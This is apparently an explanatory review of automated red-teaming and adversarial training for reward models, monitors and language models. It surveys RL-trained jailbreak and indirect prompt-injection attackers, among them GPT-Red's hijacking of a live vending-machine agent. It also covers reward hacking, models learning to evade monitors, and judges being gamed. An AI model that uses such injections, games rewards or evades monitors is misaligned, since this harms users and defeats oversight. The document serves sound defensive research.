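One example involves a request for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gave scores of 3.3 and 2.1 to two responses that tried to help, and −1.2 to a refusal full of spelling mistakes and stray capitals.

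Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM's search with random changes to the text and with a method that asks a language model to vary chosen attributes. REFORM was better than these baselines at finding good responses with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad responses with high scores. The second kind of error is more dangerous in RLHF because training pushes a model towards high scores. When the search could choose from ten or more candidate tokens, it found more of these errors, but the text was less readable.

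They then searched for variants of 5% of the training pairs, added the failures to the dataset, which grew by about 10%, and retrained the reward model. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average on text with added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, although the model did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by about three and nine of 512 test pairs. When they trained an existing reward model only on the failures, its accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The robot runner trained only against its adversary similarly lost its ordinary skill.

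The researchers used PPO only afterwards, to train a language model on the repaired scores. They tested robustness with a fixed set of changes to the text rather than an adaptive attack.

### How to tell that a high score is an error

When an adversary finds a response that a reward model scores highly, the score may be an error or the response may simply be good. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a response deserved its score. People can't always judge this easily either, and if they could, developers would have little need for a reward model.

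Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement between reward models as evidence of an error. The usefulness of this evidence depends on how strongly the models disagree. For ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05), but for the adversary's responses the correlation was −0.70. They acknowledge that the method also misses any error that both models share.

Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. If their errors have equal variance and any two have correlation $\rho$, averaging $k$ judges reduces the error as much as averaging

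$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Training also makes shared errors more important, because they are the ones that still raise the average score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models, and the model in training still found strategies that worked on them collectively. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly found that a doubt shared by the judges turns into a refusal by the trained model, and that using a jury does not prevent this.

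Human checks can find errors that models share. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while people confirmed 83%, perhaps because the adversarial responses also fooled Llama. Anyone can recognise Zhang and colleagues' gibberish as an error, but people are less reliable when a response looks right and is wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their gold-model experiments leave out this source of error because they treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition.

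Tasks with checkable answers offer firmer evidence because researchers can check whether a rising reward reflects better answers. In one experiment on questions about charts, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model only for the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained an adversary and a reward model together on mathematics problems. The reward model judges individual steps of a solution. The adversary rewrites correct steps and earns 1 if the new step is wrong but the reward model accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if it is still correct. A program decides whether a step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference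 solution. When the trained reward model guided other models through problems, they were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the strongest comparable reward model. The gain was 5.3 points on unfamiliar types of problem, but there was none on problems like those in training.

Even here, the program that supplies the correct answer is an approximation. It could mark a valid step as wrong because it departs from the reference solution, and the adversary would then earn a reward for an error that doesn't exist. The chart questions avoid this problem because the check compares only final answers, but many things people want from a language model, such as tact or good advice, can't be checked against a final answer.

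Another option is to define errors by comparison. Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful if small edits make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one, or if inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raises its score. This requires no new judgement of quality, but it assumes that the original label was right and that the edits did not improve the response. REFORM similarly assumes that a model trained on reversed preferences writes bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check the results, but this check again depends on the judges being reliable.

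False successes also affect attacks on the filters that protect deployed models. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in financial services in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. An attack could appear to succeed because it left out the personal data it was supposed to contain, or because the judge gave credit for a response that broke no rule. They recommend a separate check for each mistake.

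### Testing a monitor and training against it

Some developers use a scorer as a monitor, which watches an AI agent's behaviour and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection instead of behaving better. A fall in the number of alarms therefore doesn't show whether the model has improved or the monitor has become less useful.

Developers can still search for a monitor's errors if they keep the attacker separate from the model they deploy. They train the attacker against the monitor, use what it finds to repair the monitor, and never release the attacker, so the monitor's scores don't influence the deployed model. Bukharin and colleagues' experiment has this structure. They added their adversary's responses to the reward model's training data and trained the final language model from the original weights, not the adversary's.

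A second precaution is to hold back a monitor that no model has trained against. Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, it shows whether an improvement on one scorer also appears on another. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how models trained against one judge learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, which their answers then met. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, tended to treat these requirements as genuine and preferred those answers.

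A held-back monitor also becomes less independent each time it influences a decision. If a developer compares ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, this is a form of best-of-$n$ selection with $n = 10$. It applies far weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, but the pressure accumulates if the developer repeats the selection with every release.

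## Language models attacked by trained language models

An adversary can learn to write the text that another language model reads. In each round of training it writes a prompt $x$, the frozen victim writes a reply $y$, and a judge gives the reply a score $R(y)$, which is high if the victim has misbehaved. The adversary's policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad x \sim \pi,\quad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x),$$

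where $p$ is the victim and $\pi_0$ is the adversary before this training. The formula is almost the same as the one for RLHF, but here the adversary doesn't write the reply that earns the score. It has to learn how the victim responds, as an adversary in Go does. The KL penalty keeps its prompts close to natural language, because a developer learns more from a prompt that a person might write than from a string of random characters. The judge is usually another model, so the adversary can also earn rewards from the judge's errors.

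Researchers look for two main kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the victim should refuse to provide. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the victim reads while it works. A victim can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but to withstand an injection it has to ignore the hidden instructions and still use the rest of the material to finish the user's task.

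### One question that kept working

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The adversary was another copy of Gopher, and a smaller model classified each reply as offensive or not. They first had the adversary generate half a million questions without reinforcement learning. The classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, more than 18,000 in total.

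They then fine-tuned the adversary on the questions that had worked and trained it further with reinforcement learning. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, it drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but its questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human attackers.

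This loss of diversity doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one exploit, but it is a problem for a developer, because a repair based on one kind of question may leave every other weakness in place.

The objective itself explains part of the problem. If $\bar R(x)$ is the average score of the victim's replies to prompt $x$, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\bar R(x)/\beta}.$$

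If two prompts are equally likely under $\pi_0$ and have average scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the ideal adversary writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.01, it writes the first 22,000 times as often, although the second works nearly as well. A large $\beta$ keeps the prompts varied, but the adversary also keeps writing some that don't work.

In practice, training can narrow the range even further, because the adversary reinforces whichever success it finds first. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) trained adversaries with an extra reward for variety and then removed that reward. The adversaries then produced only a very narrow set of prompts. One prompt, written to attack GPT-2-xl, only repeated the same two words.

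### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, treated the collapse as an exploration problem and added bonuses much like those used in the robot games. Their adversary maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

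The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the adversary for being unpredictable. $B_{\text{words}}$ is higher when the prompt shares fewer short sequences of words with the adversary's earlier prompts. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ compares meanings instead. It uses a network $\phi$ that turns a sentence into a vector, and subtracts the prompt's similarity to everything in the set $\mathcal{X}$ of earlier prompts:

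$$B_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

Unlike the entropy bonus, the two novelty bonuses depend on what the adversary has already tried. An adversary that chose at random among the same ten prompts would keep receiving the entropy bonus throughout training, while its novelty bonuses would fall with every repetition. This matches the experiments, in which the entropy bonus alone made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning and had no effect on the overlap in wording. Sampling the adversary's text more randomly also helped less than the novelty bonuses did, and combining all three bonuses worked best.

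The adversary was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Against a model of the same size that continued film reviews, it drew about as many toxic replies as an adversary trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but with more varied prompts. Against two models that follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied, and it drew more toxic replies than the ordinary adversary. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring helped there because successful prompts were harder to find.

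They also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. Its official score on a standard toxicity test was 0%. The adversary found 196 prompts whose replies the judge classified as toxic, but none of the four example replies in the main text is abusive. In one, the model says that college football is not a real activity. In another, which the judge rated 94% likely to be toxic, it tells the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic for a language model. The replies are strange and sometimes false, so the search did find faults, but the judge's count of 196 probably overstates how often Llama was toxic.

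### Choosing the goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, get much of the variety in their attacks from a long list of goals that a language model writes before the adversary's training begins. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, gives car theft and bomb-making as examples of subjects on which the victim should refuse advice. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether a reply gives instructions for that crime. The adversary then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives.

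An adversary with many goals can still use the same trick for all of them. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and rewarded each new attempt for differing from the old ones. Since the goal stays the same, they wanted to compare only the tactics. They took the vector for each attack, removed the part that lies in the directions spanned by the goals, and called what remained $\phi_{\text{style}}$. The reward for variety on attempt $T$ is

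$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big),$$

so an attack has to differ from the most similar earlier attempt, and being different on average isn't enough. The full reward multiplies its parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for that goal. $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages the adversary from padding its text to look different. Multiplying the rewards prevents the adversary from giving up on one aim to do better on another. An attack scoring 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety earns 0.09, while one scoring 0.5 on both earns 0.25. If the scores were added instead, the two attacks would tie.

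The adversaries were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the victim was GPT-4 Turbo. In the jailbreak experiment, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
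| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonuses | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, reward for new tactics | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method recovered much of the variety lost under plain reinforcement learning, with a modest drop in success rate. The comparison with curiosity bonuses is less certain because their success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across training runs. Beutel and colleagues add that the attacks produced with curiosity bonuses looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their diversity score.

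The jailbreak adversaries mostly ignored the goals they were given. When the judge scored replies on whether they met the specific goal, the success rate was only 15% with one attempt and 3% with several. The success reward averaged this score with the moderation filter's, so an adversary could get half of it by eliciting any reply the filter flagged.

The method did better on indirect prompt injections, where the question about the goal was the only measure of success. The goals were mostly harmless, such as making GPT-4 Turbo include a certain phrase or answer in a certain style. Trained adversaries succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one. Each injection goal needs its own question, because whether a reply is right depends on the user's request.

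### Rare behaviour in ordinary conversation

Most of these adversaries try to make the victim break a rule. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains "investigator" agents that look for prompts leading to any behaviour a tester names. Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, compare this to Bayesian inference. If a tester wants to know which prompts could have produced reply $y$, Bayes' rule gives

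$$\Pr(x \mid y) \propto \Pr(x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor favours prompts that people are likely to write, and the second favours prompts that make the victim give this reply. Sampling repeatedly from this distribution produces varied prompts, while maximizing a score would tend to produce one. The investigator learns to produce such samples for randomly chosen behaviours, so it can respond to a new behaviour without starting again. It trains first on examples and then with DPO.

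Very rare behaviour causes a further problem, which a speaker from Transluce describes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*: the reward is too sparse to learn from. Suppose one prompt leads to the behaviour once in 10,000 replies and another once in 1,000. The second is ten times better, but if the adversary sees ten replies to each, it will almost always score zero on both. Transluce's solution is to sample from a separate proposal model, which produces the behaviour more readily, and to correct for having done so. The standard way to build such a correction uses a proposal $q$ that writes only replies showing the behaviour:

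$$\log \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big].$$

If $q$ is a perfect model of the victim's rare replies, the two sides are equal. The adversary would then receive −9.2 for the first prompt and −6.9 for the second, and could tell that the second is better. With a worse $q$ the right-hand side is lower, so it never overestimates how often the behaviour occurs. The weights that corrected for dangerous traffic in the driving tests follow the same principle.

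Transluce named its version the propensity bound. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used it to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The bound applies to the prompts the agent has found, so a developer would also need to know how often people write similar prompts to estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour.

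### Training the attacker and the defender together

The victim in all these searches stays fixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained both sides at once. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to try to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers them. The attacker also disguises harmless requests as harmful ones, so that a defender that refuses everything loses points. Each role reasons in private before it writes, and a judge decides who won.

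Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let $r(x, y)$ be the judge's rating, positive for a safe and useful reply and zero for a plain refusal. The defender wants a high rating and the attacker a low one. If training reaches an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$, then for every prompt $x$, on average over the defender's replies,

$$r\big(x, \pi_D^*(x)\big) \;\ge\; r\big(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

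The first inequality holds because the attacker can't gain by switching to $x$, and the second because the defender could always refuse and score zero. So no prompt would get a reply that the judge rates as unsafe on average.

This guarantee has the same weakness as PATROL's guarantee for the robot games, since nobody knows how far from equilibrium a finite training run stops. It also assumes the judge is always right, and a defender that refuses every request would satisfy it. The game Liu and colleagues trained on has extra rewards, some of which aren't zero-sum, so the theorem motivates their method but doesn't describe it exactly.

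They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. The next table shows how several models did on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. "Chat data" means the researchers mixed ordinary conversation into the training to keep the model useful.

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
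| Starting model | 99% | 99% |
| Meta's official safety-trained version | 68% | 98% |
| Defender trained on fixed attacks, with chat data | 43% | 89% |
| Self-RedTeam, with chat data | 24% | 81% |
| Self-RedTeam, without private reasoning or chat data | 6% | 47% |

Playing against a live attacker evidently made the defender more robust than training on a fixed collection. The abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on this test, but that figure matches a comparison of Self-RedTeam with chat data to a baseline without it. Attacks succeeded 44% less often against Self-RedTeam than against the baseline when both had the chat data, and 23% less often when neither did. Some of the gain also came from refusing more, as the right-hand column shows. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74% to 59%, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' description of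 the loss in general ability as minimal.

Self-play also helped the attacker, whose attacks were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Attacks on the fixed defender became less diverse as training went on. When a defender learns to resist a trick, the attacker stops getting reward for it and has to find another, so a defender that keeps learning partly replaces a novelty bonus.

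### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on July 15, describes an adversary trained with as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial learning from text). Like a human tester, GPT-Red sends an attack, observes what the victim does, and revises the attack.

GPT-Red learned alongside a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they could not win by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red needed stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

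Every training scenario had a threat model, which specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. Gleave and colleagues had similarly restricted their adversaries to legal moves.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its products but keeps GPT-Red itself internal, so that outsiders can't use the skills it has learned. Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender, so anyone who has the defender also has the attacker. Liu and colleagues consider the risk minimal and note that their model sometimes refused to write attacks, but a company whose model reaches millions of people has more reason to keep the attacker separate.

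By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. To compare it with people, OpenAI rebuilt an earlier public contest in which human testers had written indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red attacked a fixed GPT-5.1 and had not trained on the contest's scenarios. It found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human testers. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the gap may partly reflect persistence, though this hardly matters to a developer, who uses an automated tester partly for its persistence.

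GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's actions. It then used its attack on the live agent and achieved all three goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July. The result shows that attacks can transfer from a simulation to a deployed agent, at least when the simulation is close to the original.

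In another test, GPT-Red faced ten scenarios it had not trained on and tried to make a coding agent leak private data in each. It succeeded in more of them, and with less text, than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI only instructed that model to attack. At least part of GPT-Red's skill therefore came from the adversarial training.

### What a failure rate of 0.05% shows

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in scenarios kept out of its training. Direct injections usually reach the model as a prompt instead of inside other material. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also checked that the model's general abilities had not suffered and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

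The 0.05% success rate, or one in 2,000, is an average over single attempts, but a real attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 250 of them would succeed at least once about 12% of the time. They are not independent, and the few successes may all come from one or two scenarios, in which case most attackers would fail and a few would succeed easily.

The figure also covers a single attacker, and GPT-5.6 had trained on that attacker's work. New scenarios test whether the model recognises GPT-Red's methods in unfamiliar settings, but not how it responds to methods that GPT-Red never learned. The average also doesn't show how often each known method succeeds. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that the rate for GPT-5.6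 Sol is below 10%, which could still be far above 0.05%.

An experiment with smaller models shows that a defence's low failure rate against known attacks can reveal little about how it will perform against an attacker that learns. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two defended versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Against five kinds of injection written in advance, the defences failed 0.52% and 0.48% of the time. The researchers then used an attacker that rewrote its injection up to 248 times per task, learning from each result. It broke the first defence on 30% of tasks but the second on only 5%. This test was harder by design, since one success in up to 248 attempts counted as a failure, and it had only 40 tasks.

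Adaptive attacks have bypassed many published jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had looked strong against attacks written beforehand. GPT-Red is a better test than a fixed list of attacks because it revises its attacks as it goes, but its training ended before GPT-5.6 existed. A test equivalent to those on retrained robots and repaired Go programs would resume GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and report how much computation it needed to start winning again. OpenAI has published no such result. It does say that it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up self-play, which suggests that a stronger attacker would find more.

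Besides the 0.05% figure, OpenAI still relies on human testers, outside experts and monitoring. According to its safety report on GPT-5.6, the company also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, 13 times as many as the cyclic adversary in Go needed, on faster chips than the Go attack used. OpenAI will continue automated testing while the model is in use.

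### Did more attacks make agents weaker?

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that, in a study by He and colleagues, agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller one. The study's results are more encouraging than that summary suggests, though the finding would undermine the whole approach if it were generally true.

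He and colleagues compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train the adversary with GRPO, an algorithm that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use for red teaming in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The adversary writes a group of injections for the same task, and training makes an injection more likely if it did better than the group's average and less likely if it did worse. The victim was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model acting as an agent in 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

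The researchers retrained one copy of the agent on each collection and attacked both with three methods that neither copy had seen, two of which adapted to the agent. In the worst of the three attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy failed on 27.5%. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour instead of learning by trial and error. They also built a third tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the worst failure rate for each retrained agent.

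| Agent and type of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Number of attacks (Qwen3-4B / Llama-8B) | 4,282 / 1,671 | 7,132 / 1,783 | 8,299 / 2,112 |

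PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. But Zorz notes that there were only 40 test tasks, and the largest gap, 19 failures against 11, is about two standard errors. The other three gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the failure rates apply to known weak spots, not ordinary use.

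The last column rules out collection size as the cause, since PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection and the agents trained on it were the most robust in every row. He and colleagues think robustness depends on how many different strategies a collection contains. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

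PIPETTE-Red rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short dictionary of basic strategies. For a new injection, another model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains it. If $E$ is that rating, the adversary's extra reward is

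$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 - E & \text{if the attack succeeds,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attack receives almost no reward if it only rewords an old one or if it is new but fails. The researchers rebuild the dictionary at regular intervals, so a new strategy soon stops counting as new.

He and colleagues used the same ratings to check their explanation. As RL-Hammer's training went on, its dictionary stopped getting better at explaining a separate set of published attacks, levelling off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B. PISmith's dictionary also stagnated or declined, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding the same few tricks, though nobody has compared the ratings with human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety was the only cause.

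Repetition would explain why PISmith's extra attacks didn't help, but not why they would do harm. Copies of a few common tricks may have taken up training time that the agent would otherwise have spent on rarer ones. The apparent harm could also be due to chance, given the size of the test.

The supervised agents in the table look safer than those trained by reinforcement learning, but they had also become less useful. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and only 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and an agent that abandons its work is hard to hijack. He and colleagues therefore designed their own retraining method, which has the agent check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. The method also gives feedback on individual words, according to whether they become more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection or to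 obey it. After this retraining, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks. The strongest adaptive attack hijacked it on 2.5% of the test tasks, down from 17.5% before any defence.

That attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts per task, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might do better. They ran only one round, in which PIPETTE-Red attacked the original agent and the agent then trained on the results, so they would have missed any weakness that the retraining created. A second round might be difficult to start, because an adversary trained from scratch could fail so often against the hardened agent that it had nothing to learn from. The attackers of KataGo solved this problem by practising on weaker versions of the program first. GPT-Red had a similar curriculum because its defenders grew stronger while it was learning.
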